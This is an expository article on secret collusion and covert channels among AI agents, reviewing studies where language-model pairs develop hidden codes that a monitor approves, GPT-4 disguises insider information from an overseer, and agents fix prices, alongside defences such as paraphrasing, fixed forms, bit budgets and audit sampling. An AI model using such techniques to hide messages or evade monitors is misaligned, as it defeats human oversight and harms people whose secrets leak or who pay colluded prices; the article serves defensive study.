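Suppose an agent knows one private yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely, and always sends one of two ordinary messages. It sends the first message two-thirds of the time. Pandey and colleagues show that, with these frequencies, the agent could leak anywhere from zero to 0.459 bits. Over two independent rounds, the upper limit is 1.099 bits, or 1.394 if the sender knows both private facts in advance. The monitor already knows the frequencies exactly, so collecting more messages would not narrow the range.

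Even if a monitor checks the agents' work against the correct answer to every task, it can determine the total leak only if, for each task, either the honest message has just one possible form or there is nothing private left to reveal. In a test with a small open model that routed incident reports, a compromised sender revealed a private bit in all 8,192 messages. It still routed 98.6% of the reports correctly, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender.

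### How secret collusion could arise

The ability to hide a message is only one part of collusion. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* formally describes collusion in terms of the channels between agents, the monitor, the knowledge the agents share, and their incentives.

In this account, any group of agents can share a channel, and a message on it reaches every member of the group at once, as in a shared log. The monitor may be software, a person or both. The weakest monitor only reads the channels. Stronger ones can also inspect each agent's internal state, simulate how the agent would respond, insert messages, or change the agent itself.

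To use a hidden channel, two agents need the same list of possible hidden messages and the same rules for writing and reading them. They have to settle on these without discussing them openly. This is easy if the rules are common knowledge, meaning that each agent knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Otherwise, they may each pick an option that stands out, like two people separated in a strange town who both head for the main square. They may also work out a convention over repeated exchanges.

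The incentive comes from a conflict between an agent's main goal and the rules for pursuing it. Let an agent's total score be

J = g + h,

where g measures the main goal and h the rules. Suppose agents score 10 when they work honestly and 13 when they collude, with a penalty of 5 if the monitor catches them. Honest work then earns 10, open collusion 8 and undetected collusion 13. An agent trained to maximise its score has a reason to collude secretly, even if nobody meant to teach it deception.

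*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* concludes that secret collusion earns more than honest work, and that honest work earns more than open collusion. The second claim holds only if the penalty exceeds the gain from colluding, which the paper's two conditions do not guarantee. With a penalty of 2, open collusion would earn 11, more than honest work. The argument for secret collusion does not need this assumption, but it does depend on the monitor missing the collusion. With the original penalty, honesty would be the better choice if the monitor caught more than 60% of attempts.

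### What models could do in 2024

The same paper tested models up to GPT-4, which were not very good at hiding messages. When two copies of GPT-4 each had to choose the hiding scheme the other would choose, they matched about 56% of the time for simple schemes and about 16% for complex ones. In group tests with an overseer, GPT-4 coordinated through hidden messages without detection about 26% of the time. It could not carry out standard encryption without tools.

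In a more concerning case study, GPT-4 had inside information about companies and instructions not to share it, and a user asked it for investment advice. It refused to give company-specific advice until it and the user both knew something that it believed the overseer didn't, and then it passed on the information in disguised form. The paper still concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk from models of that generation.

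In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues found that leading models could not hide short messages from a monitor under ordinary conditions, but could with extra help, such as private space to work in and a chance to agree on a scheme. In 2026, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues concluded in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that the main obstacle for agents with tools is now agreeing on a common scheme rather than building one.

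### Agents that develop a shared code

Agents can overcome that obstacle by working together. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents that started with no shared code and had no private way to agree on one.

In the main task, one agent worked for a security provider and knew which of four network connections was malicious. It was told to keep this confidential and to write a short summary of a public report that did not contain the answer. The other agent, working for a customer, read the summary and chose a connection to block. A monitor saw only the report and the summary, and was told to stop any disclosure or coded message. After each round, both agents learned whether the choice was right, and the sender also saw what the receiver had chosen. The pair scored a point for each right choice.

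Each sender played ten games of 60 rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol was always the receiver and the monitor. The table gives the results at the end of the games. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and a blocked summary counts as a failure.

| Sender | Right choices | Summaries delivered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
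| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Opus established a channel in only three of its ten games. The monitor rejected most of Sonnet's final summaries. Sol and Terra succeeded in every game, and the monitor approved everything they sent at the end. Dineen and colleagues suggest that some models may have crossed a threshold in ability.

With four equally likely answers, an accuracy of 98.8% means each summary carried at least 1.9 of a possible 2 bits. That is far below the entropy of a paragraph, but enough to reveal the whole secret.

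The receiver needed the history of earlier rounds. Without it, the receiver read the same summaries from Sol with 26.2% accuracy, which is close to guessing. Dineen and colleagues also picked out 228 summaries from Sol and Terra that made no claims beyond the report and contained no obvious spelling trick. The receiver got 220 of these right with its history and 63 without it. A monitor that judges each message separately is in much the same position as a receiver with no history.

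Clearing the receiver's memory between tasks might therefore help, although the agents would lose context they use for legitimate work. Limiting the receiver's memory to the last eight rounds was not enough, as it still got 95.6% right when Sol was sending. In separate tests, fresh copies of Sol already agreed on what some sets of messages should mean, so two agents may not always need a shared history.

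The experiment made collusion attractive by rewarding the team for something its instructions forbade, and it gave the agents frequent, accurate feedback. In a simpler version of the game, pairs of Sol agents that stopped receiving feedback after eight rounds finished about 29 percentage points behind pairs that kept receiving it. Agents in real use may get slower or less reliable feedback, and may have to distinguish more than four secrets.

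### Writing and reading are separate skills

Most studies count a hidden message as successful if the receiver recovers it. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) show that this measure can overcount or undercount successes. They gave three smaller models a hidden message, a rule for encoding it and an ordinary task such as giving travel advice. They then used a program to look for the message directly in 7,200 responses.

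In 168 cases, the message was in the text but the receiver missed it. Measuring only recovery would have wrongly attributed these failures to the sender. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the receiver read the message accurately. When Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the original message 44 times and the altered one four times. When they replaced the whole message, it read 48 of 49 correctly, so it was probably correcting the one-letter changes as if they were spelling mistakes.

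The models also differed greatly. The table's middle columns show how many of 400 texts exactly followed each of two rules; the second rule needed longer texts. The last column shows how many hidden messages each model recovered from the same 158 texts.

| Model | First rule | Second rule | Messages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 374 | 338 | 157 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 262 | 1 |
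| GPT-5.4-mini | 210 | 17 | 19 |

GPT-5.4-mini usually failed the second rule because it wrote too little. Gemini had written 153 of the 158 shared texts, which may have helped it read them. In a set of 72 texts, instructions on how to extract the message raised Claude's successes from 5 to 57 and GPT's from 16 to 30.

Some texts hid messages in forms that the instructions had not specified. The checking program missed 706 such texts, 675 of them by Gemini, until the researchers extended it, and it may still miss others.

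These results measure how well the models follow instructions to hide something, but do not show that the models would try it unprompted or that a monitor would miss it. They also suggest that a failed transmission is weak evidence of safety, since a different receiver may be able to read the same text.

### Paraphrasing

An active warden can paraphrase each message before delivering it. This removes information hidden in the exact wording but leaves any hidden in the choice of what to say.

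*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* gives a limit for an ideal paraphraser. It treats writing as two steps, in which the model first chooses a meaning and then chooses words for it. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and makes a fresh choice of words. The hidden capacity that remains is therefore at most

H(meaning),

the entropy of the model's choice of meaning, which the paper calls semantic entropy. Suppose an agent could recommend any of four equally good suppliers, and each recommendation has 60 bits of entropy in its wording. The message has 62 bits of entropy in total, assuming its meaning is clear. Paraphrasing removes 60 and leaves two.

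The paper gives a short proof of its limit, but the limit holds only if the sender chooses each meaning as often as it normally would. Suppose an agent normally recommends one supplier 90% of the time and another 10%. The semantic entropy is 0.47 bits, as with the office blind. A colluding agent that recommended each supplier half the time could send a full bit, at a greater risk of detection. A designer who wants a limit that holds for every sender can use the base-2 logarithm of the number of plausible meanings, which is one bit here.

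Real paraphrasers also fall short of the ideal. Dineen and colleagues had a separate copy of Sol rewrite the final summaries from their ten Sol games, and the receiver's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 45%. If the errors were spread evenly, that would leave about 0.14 bits per summary, down from 1.9.

The agents did much better when they could adapt to the paraphraser. In three new games, it rewrote every summary from the first round on. The pairs learned more slowly but finished with accuracies of 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, while the pairs in all three comparison games without paraphrasing reached 100%. By the same calculation, even the worst pair with paraphrasing conveyed about 0.8 bits per summary. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that testing a paraphraser only on an established code can make it look much more effective than it is.

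Paraphrasing can also damage the message. Some rewrites changed facts, for example by saying that someone was actively reviewing logs when the original said only that the logs were available. The researchers judged that only 28 of the 160 summaries were supported by the report and kept their facts when rewritten. On those 28, the receiver's correct answers fell from 28 to 12, so factual mistakes were not the only cause of the disruption. Every rewrite also adds a delay, and a paraphraser that tried to change the meaning as well as the wording would need to understand the task in detail.

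### Fixed forms

A designer can remove the choice of wording by making agents fill in a form. If there are K ways to fill in the form, each completed form carries at most log₂ K bits. Unlike a paraphraser, the software that enforces the form does not have to determine whether two sentences mean the same thing.

Pandey and colleagues tested this on their incident-routing task. The sender read an incident record and wrote the fault type, its severity and a short summary. A simple program used the fault type and severity to choose one of 16 routes. The record also had private fields irrelevant to routing.

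The researchers inserted trusted software, which they call a canonical task interface, that reduced each message to the chosen route or the word "reject". With 17 possible outputs, a message can carry at most about 4.1 bits. But the route itself needs four of those bits, so this limit alone does not show that the private fields are safe.

A tighter limit follows from the task. If every incident has one correct route and the sender always chooses it, the output depends only on the incident, and the private fields cannot affect it. A dishonest sender can leak private information only by sometimes choosing the wrong route. If it does so in a fraction ε of cases, the leak per message is at most

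h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1),

where h is the binary entropy function from Shannon's formula. The first term covers whether the route is wrong, and the second covers which wrong output the sender chose.

The compromised sender made mistakes in 1.4% of cases, which gives a limit of 0.163 bits per message. Pandey and colleagues prove a stricter limit of twice the error rate, or 0.028 bits, for a private yes-or-no fact that is equally likely to be true or false whatever the correct route is. Both limits hold for any sender, even one that shares a secret key with the receiver. In the test, a receiver that had recovered the private bit every time now did no better than guessing.

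At 0.163 bits per message, sending a 256-bit key would take at least 1,570 messages. A sender could send the key faster by making more mistakes. If it misrouted 10% of incidents, the limit would rise to 0.87 bits per message, but people who depended on the routing would have a good chance of noticing. The operator has to keep measuring the error rate against correct answers to know which limit applies.

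In this experiment, the receiver made the same decision with and without the form in all 57,344 comparisons, because it had never used the summary. An agent that needs an explanation, a plan or a piece of code would lose much more by using the form, and Pandey and colleagues exclude receivers that need free text from their result. The tighter limit also depends on the task having one right answer. If three routes were equally good, the sender could convey up to 1.6 bits through its choice of route without making any mistakes.

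The proof is strong, but it applies to a narrow kind of work. A team of agents might use forms for routine handovers and keep free text for the few messages that need it. Those messages would need some other limit.

### A bit budget for each destination

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) proposes giving each destination a budget of hidden bits that refills at a steady rate. The limiter at a cluster's edge works the same way but counts bytes. A scanner estimates how many bits each message could hide and subtracts that number from the budget. When the budget runs out, the system delays or blocks further suspicious messages to that destination.

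For example, the scanner counts up to six bits for each character in a block of base64, a standard way of writing data as text. A 256-bit key takes 44 characters and would count as 264 bits. If the allowance were 100 bits, the system would hold the message back.

The scanner is designed to overestimate how much a message could hide. This is safer, but it means that a legitimate attachment or a long random identifier can use up the budget. Metere therefore recommends running the scanner in log-only mode until operators know what normal traffic looks like.

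It is harder to decide how many bits to count for ordinary prose. The compression results for chatbot conversations suggest up to 1.5 bits of entropy per token, so a 200-token update could use 300 bits of the budget. At that rate, few agents could work within a budget small enough to protect a key. But if the scanner counts few or no bits for normal-looking text, Sol's two bits per summary would go almost uncounted. The budget therefore limits only the kinds of hiding that the scanner can recognise and estimate.

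The system also has filters that rewrite messages to remove places where data could hide. Metere tested them against fifteen working methods of hiding data in text, images and audio, and estimated the mutual information between the bits sent and the bits received. With every filter active, the measured capacity fell to zero for fourteen methods. The remaining method hid data in the overall brightness of images. The filter could limit this data to three bits per image by default, but couldn't remove it all without spoiling the pictures.

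The default settings are less strict so that they don't damage legitimate messages. They closed five of the text channels completely and left four completely open, although the system flagged every use of those four.

These measurements apply to particular senders and are not upper bounds. Metere did not measure the most powerful filter, in which a language model rephrases the whole message, because its output varies from run to run. There is reason to be cautious about that filter, because the agents studied by Dineen and colleagues learned to communicate through a paraphraser.

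### Batching and padding

Limits on a message's content do not cover its length or timing. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that would control both. It would collect outgoing requests and release them in fixed time windows, and it would send outputs in fixed-size blocks, filling unused space with random data. For highly sensitive work, it would add fixed forms and lists of permitted values.

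If a message can be any length up to 4,096 bytes, an agent can hide 12 bits in its choice of length. Padding every message to a multiple of 1,024 bytes leaves only four lengths, which can carry two bits. Padding every message to 4,096 bytes would remove this channel, but a one-line reply would then take up as much space as the longest report.

Time windows work similarly. An agent that can send a message at any millisecond within a minute has 60,000 choices, or almost 16 bits. If the system releases messages only at the end of each minute, an observer learns at most whether one was sent, which is a single bit. Each message would arrive half a minute later on average, so a task with 100 exchanges would take 50 minutes longer.

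Zhao and colleagues have not built or measured the system. They acknowledge that it could not eliminate covert channels and that fixed windows may slow agents down. Metere tested timing controls and found that rounding sending times left about a fifth of the channel's capacity. Releasing messages at a constant pace reduced the measured capacity to zero, but Metere leaves this setting optional because users would notice the delay.

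Even with fixed sizes and windows, an agent can choose whether to send a message. With ten-second windows, that choice can carry 0.1 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about 43 minutes. The Orange Book's guideline was that systems should be able to audit channels above that rate. If the agents used the routing form and sent one message per window, this choice could carry about six times as much as the messages' content. The system could hide the choice by sending a dummy message whenever an agent didn't send one. Metere includes such cover traffic but turns it off by default because it is intrusive.

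## Harm that needs few bits or none

Stealing a large model at 0.1 bits per second, the Orange Book guideline's threshold for auditing, is too slow to be practical, but a short secret can still get out in time to be useful. The table gives transfer times at that rate and at 1 gigabyte a day, or about 93,000 bits per second.

| What leaves | Bits | At 0.1 bits per second | At 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
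| A 1-terabyte model | 8 trillion | 2.5 million years | 2.7 years |
| A 100-megabyte adapter | 800 million | 250 years | 2.4 hours |
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 43 minutes | 3 thousandths of a second |
| One agreed signal | 1 | 10 seconds | 11 millionths of a second |

The main objection to capacity limits, based on the lower rows, is that harm does not depend on the number of bits. A cap slows every transfer by the same factor. If it makes stealing the model take millions of years, it still lets the key out in less than an hour and the signal in ten seconds, which gives nobody time to step in.

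### Adapters and keys

An adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model, can be worth stealing by itself. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* considers a team that runs a publicly available model on its own machines with a private adapter. A thief can download the model, so they would only need to steal the adapter.

The post's author puts such adapters at 10 to 200 megabytes. The author estimates that a team's model requests and coding agents send out about 5 gigabytes a week, or 0.7 gigabytes a day, based on the habits of about 20 colleagues in AI safety. A thief who could use all of that traffic would need about 20 minutes to steal the smallest adapter and about seven hours to steal the largest (the post rounds this up to eight).

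Compressing the traffic increases the minimum time needed to steal an adapter by the same factor as for a full model, but the adapter takes much less time to steal in the first place. For a 100-megabyte adapter and 1 gigabyte of traffic a day, lossless compression with specialised models would raise the minimum from 2.4 hours to about a day, and rewriting the answers would raise it to about two days. To get ten days from a cap alone, the team would have to limit outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a day, a seventieth of what the author thinks it needs. These are rough guesses about one kind of team, but any organisation with a small private adapter and busy agents will have a similar problem.

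A cap on traffic is almost useless for protecting keys, because even a very slow covert channel can leak them. It helps to replace keys often. At 0.1 bits per second, a thief would receive at most 180 bits of a 256-bit key that changes every half hour before it expired. But an expired key still opens anything the thief recorded while it was in use, and a key to stored files remains valuable as long as the thief has a copy of them.

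### The small message criterion

Moskowitz and Kang (1994) argued in *Covert Channels* that evaluators should not rely on capacity alone. Capacity describes a channel's behavior over a very long time, so it suits large files but can be badly misleading for short messages. To show this, they constructed a channel that has zero capacity but never makes an error.

The channel has two signals, so each use carries one bit. The first use takes 1 tick of the clock, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and each later use takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits therefore takes

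1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 ticks.

The average rate is n / (2^n − 1) bits per tick, which falls towards zero as n grows, so the capacity is zero. But the first four bits still arrive without error in 15 ticks. If a tick is a millisecond, ten bits take about a second, 20 bits take 17 minutes, 30 bits take 12 days and 40 bits take 35 years. The channel is too slow to steal a key, but it could leak the answer to a yes-or-no question in a millisecond.

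Their other example is a channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise ever after. Its capacity is also zero.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed adding a "small message criterion", which covers the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to arrive, and its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives. An operator might tolerate a ten-bit leak that takes a week but not one that takes a second. Fidelity matters because a garbled message may be harmless. For a single yes-or-no answer, a receiver can be right half the time by guessing, so the operator would have to keep the fidelity close to 50%.

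The criterion can set much stricter limits than a general rule about rates. Gligor's limit for session keys came from the same kind of reasoning, but a single bit is harder to protect than a key. A steady, noiseless channel would have to stay below about 0.00003 bits per second to avoid leaking one bit within eight hours.

Moskowitz and Kang intended operators to use the criterion together with capacity and to tighten it for more sensitive data, which would reduce performance somewhat. They suggested no values and left the detailed trade-offs to future work. They thought their own Pump did well on the criterion because its design makes it hard to send even the smallest message quickly.

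### One bit about the right fact

The small message criterion protects secrets that the operator has already identified as short and sensitive, but an agent may find others. Schroeder de Witt, whom Pandey and colleagues cite in their work on monitoring, raised this problem of strategic confinement.

Suppose a medical record contains 1,000 yes-or-no facts, one of which would get the patient fired if their employer found out. A faulty program that leaks one fact at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing that one. An agent that understands the record can reveal it every time, even though the channel still carries only one bit.

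The receiver also has to know which fact the bit refers to. Naming one item in a list of 1,000 takes about ten bits, but two agents with similar general knowledge may not have to name it, because both can work out what an employer would most want to know. Schroeder de Witt argues that this shared sense of what stands out identifies the fact without using the channel. Without it, agents that both know the order of the facts in the record would still need only 11 bits, which take less than two minutes to send at 0.1 bits per second.

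Schroeder de Witt accepts that this can be described as ordinary data compression, in which a codebook agreed in advance makes a message shorter, since Shannon's theory has always allowed senders to use any code. But a strategic agent preserves whatever will do the most damage, rather than as much of the record as possible, which is the usual aim of compression. Researchers who study "quantitative information flow" already measure leaks by their value to an adversary, but in their models the analyst specifies beforehand what is valuable. Here the agents decide, and they may choose a fact the analyst did not think of.

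According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if the designer can also establish at least one of three things:

- the sender is not strategic;
- the agents lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact;
- the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact.

A designer can hardly claim the first for a capable language model. The second is difficult too, because models learn from much the same text, and Schroeder de Witt says it is far from clear which tools could control what agents have in common. The third can at least be quantified. If one patient in 100 has received a diagnosis, whether a given patient has it carries only 0.08 bits of entropy, so the channel would have to leak less than that about each patient over its entire lifetime.

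Taken literally, even this condition is too lenient. If a fact is equally likely to be true or false, a limit of half a bit is below its entropy of one bit but still lets a receiver guess correctly up to 89% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt says the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact, which is the safer test.

Schroeder de Witt also expects the problem to get worse as models improve. Planning, tool use and a better understanding of other agents all help agents coordinate, and customers pay for these abilities. Overseers get better models too, but they use them mainly to read, probe and restrict messages, and restricting messages may not reduce the harm. The experiments by Dineen and colleagues give this prediction a little support, because the monitor ran the same model as the best sender and still approved its final summaries. But one game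 with constant feedback is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Collusion in the open

Agents can collude without hiding anything. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the AI testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed common price levels to rival agents in Vending-Bench, a business simulation. The model later wrote to itself that "my pricing coordination worked".

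The messages meant what they appeared to mean, so it didn't matter how much hidden information they could carry. A monitor could have caught the collusion by reading the proposals and checking them against the rule that competitors must not agree on prices.

Reading agents' messages helps less when every message is true and permitted. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that cooperating agents could lead other models to false conclusions using only true public statements, with average success rates above 70%. A monitor that checks each statement separately will find nothing wrong, because the agents deceive by choosing which true statements to share. A smaller message budget would not necessarily help, since a shorter list of true statements can be just as selective.

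### Coordination without a message

Pricing agents can also keep prices high without sending each other any messages. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave two GPT-4 agents one firm each and had them set prices for 300 rounds. After each round, an agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profit. It could also read notes it had written to itself in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was also an AI.

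If each unit costs 1 to supply, the experiment's demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 and make about 50% more profit. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. In one, they warned the agents not to do anything that undermined profitability, and in the other, they pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

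With both prompts, prices over the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly level, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. In a later version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

Prices seem to have taken the place of messages. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to respond with lower prices for several rounds. To test whether fear of a price war kept prices up, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, so this fear is probably one cause among several.

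Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a standard economic model to explain how such an arrangement can last. Each seller keeps its price high until the other undercuts it, and then both compete for ever. Let c be a seller's profit per round while both prices are high, u its profit in the one round when it undercuts, and n its profit per round under normal competition. Let δ be the value it places on a unit of profit in the next round compared with one now. Keeping the price high pays if

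c / (1 − δ) ≥ u + δn / (1 − δ), which means δ ≥ (u − c) / (u − n).

If the three profits are 12, 15 and 10, δ has to be at least 0.6. A seller who cares less than that about the next round will undercut.

In this model, each seller chooses between two prices, so the choice carries at most one bit per round. The sellers need no more than that to keep the arrangement going. An analyst looking for covert channels would find none, because the market's rules allow every seller to set a price and see its competitor's. Rounding prices to remove hidden digits would not stop the arrangement either.

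### How fragile the arrangement is

Keppo and colleagues argue that earlier experiments made collusion look easier than it is by pairing nearly identical agents. They ran a similar market with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, and changed one factor at a time. They made agents patient or impatient by changing how far ahead the prompt told them to look. Q-learning, in the table, is an older trial-and-error learning method.

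| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with less data on its competitor's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one adaptive Q-learning program | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

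Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Prices were higher with three sellers than with two, although the agents took longer to settle. Adding a fourth and fifth seller weakened collusion.

This seems to conflict with Fish and colleagues' report that their results hold when firms use different pricing algorithms. Much of the disagreement is about size. An increase of 7% or 10% is less than half of 22%, but customers still pay more than they would in a competitive market. Both groups used simulated markets, and Keppo and colleagues say companies started using such agents too recently for much public data to exist.

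### What capacity limits still achieve

The argument about strategic agents barely weakens the case for using a cap to protect model weights. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that the usual reasoning still works where the harm is spread over many bits. This is true of weights, because a thief with a thousandth of a model can't run it, and carefully choosing which thousandth to steal doesn't help much.

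A capacity limit forces the sender to choose which short secrets to leak. At 0.1 bits per second, a sender can leak 2,880 bits in an eight-hour day. That is enough for 11 encryption keys, or for one yes-or-no fact about each of 2,880 patients if both answers are equally likely. If the sender has access to a million patients' records, the limit protects the other 997,120 patients for that day, but not the ones the sender picks. A strategic agent will choose the most valuable secrets, so the limit reduces the number of victims more than the harm to each.

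Designers can reduce the harm further by limiting what an agent knows. If S is a secret, K is everything the agent has seen and M is its message, then

I(S;M) ≤ I(S;K).

A message cannot reveal more about a secret than the agent knows. An agent that books appointments does not need to see diagnoses. If they are withheld and nothing else in its records hints at them, it can't leak them through a channel of any capacity. When an agent does need sensitive data, a restricted message format can help. In a routing task that Pandey and colleagues tested, such a format limited the leak about a private yes-or-no fact to at most 0.028 bits. Limiting what pricing agents know can also reduce collusion, as Keppo and colleagues found when one agent had less data on past prices.

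Limits on what agents may do are the main protection against a single agreed signal. A bit that means "now" is not much use to an agent that cannot move money or change a system without someone else's approval. Schroeder de Witt wants designers to work out which joint actions agents could still take under all the restrictions on communication, and how much harm the worst could do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) matches the methods that human institutions use against collusion to possible controls on AI agents.

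Instructions give a company only limited control over the prices its agents set. In tests by Keppo and colleagues, GPT-5-mini agents responded to prompts that told them to avoid collusion. But Fish and colleagues found that harmless-looking differences in wording changed prices substantially, so a regulator could not easily tell from a company's instructions what its agents would do. Keppo and colleagues recommend judging the agents by the prices they reach, which is possible even when there is no message to inspect. That would not work for a leaked diagnosis, because the employer would already know it by the time anyone could measure the harm.

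## What an audit can detect and attest

In a design audit, auditors check whether the list of covert channels is complete and whether the capacity limit on each one is sound. In a records audit, they take a sample of the logged outputs and check whether a trusted machine reproduces them. In a behaviour audit, they look for signs that somebody is using a channel, and add up the evidence as new traffic arrives.

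A design audit can establish how much data could leak, whether or not anyone tries to leak it. Sampling and monitoring can establish that a leak above a certain size would probably have been detected.

### Auditing the design

Cankaya and colleagues list the channels that would remain in their proposed hashing gateway after all their defences: up to 40 megabits per second in the model's outputs, about a kilobit a day in faked failures, and an unknown amount in the opening and closing of connections. A design auditor could not attest to the total until someone had estimated that last figure, although the outputs would probably account for most of it.

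The auditor also has to look for channels missing from the list. Cankaya and colleagues mention two candidates in passing. If the operator can freely choose the keys that encrypt its connections, the keys can carry data, so the operator and the inspector might have to generate them jointly. Traffic may also include numbers that no replay can reproduce, such as timestamps, fan speeds and GPU temperatures. The gateway would not alter these, so a rule would have to limit how many may leave. The limit would have to be strict, because if each of 200,000 GPUs reported its temperature once a second with two unpredictable digits, the readings could carry 1.3 million bits per second.

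For inference verification, much of the audit would consist of checking the assumptions behind the bounds that Rinberg and colleagues prove, such as that the verification code is untampered and the logs are complete. Any software update can change whether these assumptions hold, so someone has to keep checking them, whereas a mathematician needs to check the proof only once.

### Checking a sample of records

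Rerunning every answer would be expensive, so auditors can check a random sample instead. Suppose a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them. Each check misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and all k miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records. If an inspector checks 3,200 records, the chance of missing every misreported one is 0.999^3,200, or about 4%, so the inspector has a 96% chance of finding at least one. This chance is nearly the same whether the log holds a million records or a trillion.

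If all 3,200 records are correct, the auditor can attest that the share of false records is probably below 0.1%, but not that it is zero. With a higher share, the audit would have found no false records less than about 4% of the time.

Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of messages carry hidden data, checking 460 messages gives a 99% chance of picking at least one that does. A single odd answer may result from rounding, so an auditor might want to see a hundred before accusing anyone, which would take 12,460 checks. That is still a tiny sample for a provider that sends out a terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages, which comes to 500 million messages.

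Sampling works well for protecting weights because a thief has to tamper with many messages. To extract a 1-terabyte model from that provider within a year, the thief would have to fill at least 0.27% of all messages with nothing but weights. About 1,700 checks spread over the year would have a 99% chance of picking at least one of those messages. If the thief used only one message in a million, the theft would take about 2,700 years. But a 256-bit key fits in a single message, and 3,200 checks of one day's traffic would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking that message.

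These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every false record in the sample. If a replay exposed only one in ten of those records, the 96% in the first example would fall to 27%. If a server hid data only in the rounding differences that the verifier has to tolerate, every answer would pass, however many the auditor checked.

### Secret samples and tamper-evident logs

Sampling fails if a thief can predict which records the auditor will check, because the thief can then put the weights in the others. The auditor should therefore choose the records at random, only after they are fixed. In the gateway design, the operator has to commit to the hashes of its traffic before the inspector decides which ones to challenge.

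Rinberg and colleagues compare random checks to the panopticon, an 18th-century prison design in which a single guard could look into any cell without the inmates knowing which, so they all had a reason to behave. Random checks deter theft only if getting caught has serious consequences and the thief cannot take everything at once. The second condition holds for weights because of their size, but not for a key, which is small enough to take at once.

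The log also has to match what the server sent. A compromised server could leave an answer out, or it could record the honest answer and send the customer a different one, in which case the auditor would successfully replay an answer nobody received. To prevent this, a trusted device outside the server has to record the traffic.

An attacker might also alter the log later. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing the records in a Merkle tree, a structure built by hashing every record, then repeatedly hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left. Changing any record changes that final hash. If other systems keep copies of the hashes they have seen and regularly check that these are still in the tree, an attacker would have to compromise many systems at once to hide a change. This protects records only after they enter the tree, so it doesn't help if a record was already false when it was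 added.

Checking answers for hidden data can also intrude on customers' privacy. Rinberg and colleagues propose counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, and looking more closely only at users whose count exceeds a set level.

### The square-root law

A leak too small to detect in one answer may still be detectable over thousands. For small changes to ordinary text, the divergence between honest and altered answers grows with the square of the change. A sender who halves the hidden data in each answer therefore gives the warden a quarter as much evidence per answer. The sender can then write four times as many answers at the same risk, but together they carry only twice as much hidden data as before.

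In general, the amount M that a sender can hide in n answers at a fixed risk of detection grows as

M ∝ √n.

Under the square-root law of steganography, the number of bits a sender can safely hide grows with the square root of the number of tokens sent. Suppose a sender can safely hide 1,000 bits in a million tokens. A 256-bit key would then take about 66,000 tokens, but a 1-terabyte model would take 64 trillion trillion tokens. At a constant rate of 1,000 bits per million tokens, the model would take only 8,000 trillion. Estimates of theft times usually assume that a thief can keep up the same undetected rate indefinitely. If the defender keeps adding up the evidence, the estimated times may be far too short.

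The law applies only if hidden data leaves some statistical trace. If the sender reproduces the ordinary distribution exactly, as in Cachin's perfectly secure methods, the evidence never grows and the hidden data can increase in proportion to the number of answers. The law also gives no figure for the first million tokens, so someone has to measure it for each system. If the warden's model of honest traffic is slightly wrong, that error also accumulates and eventually looks like a leak.

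### A monitor that can run indefinitely

Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If a provider tests every answer with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm across 250 honest answers is 92%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

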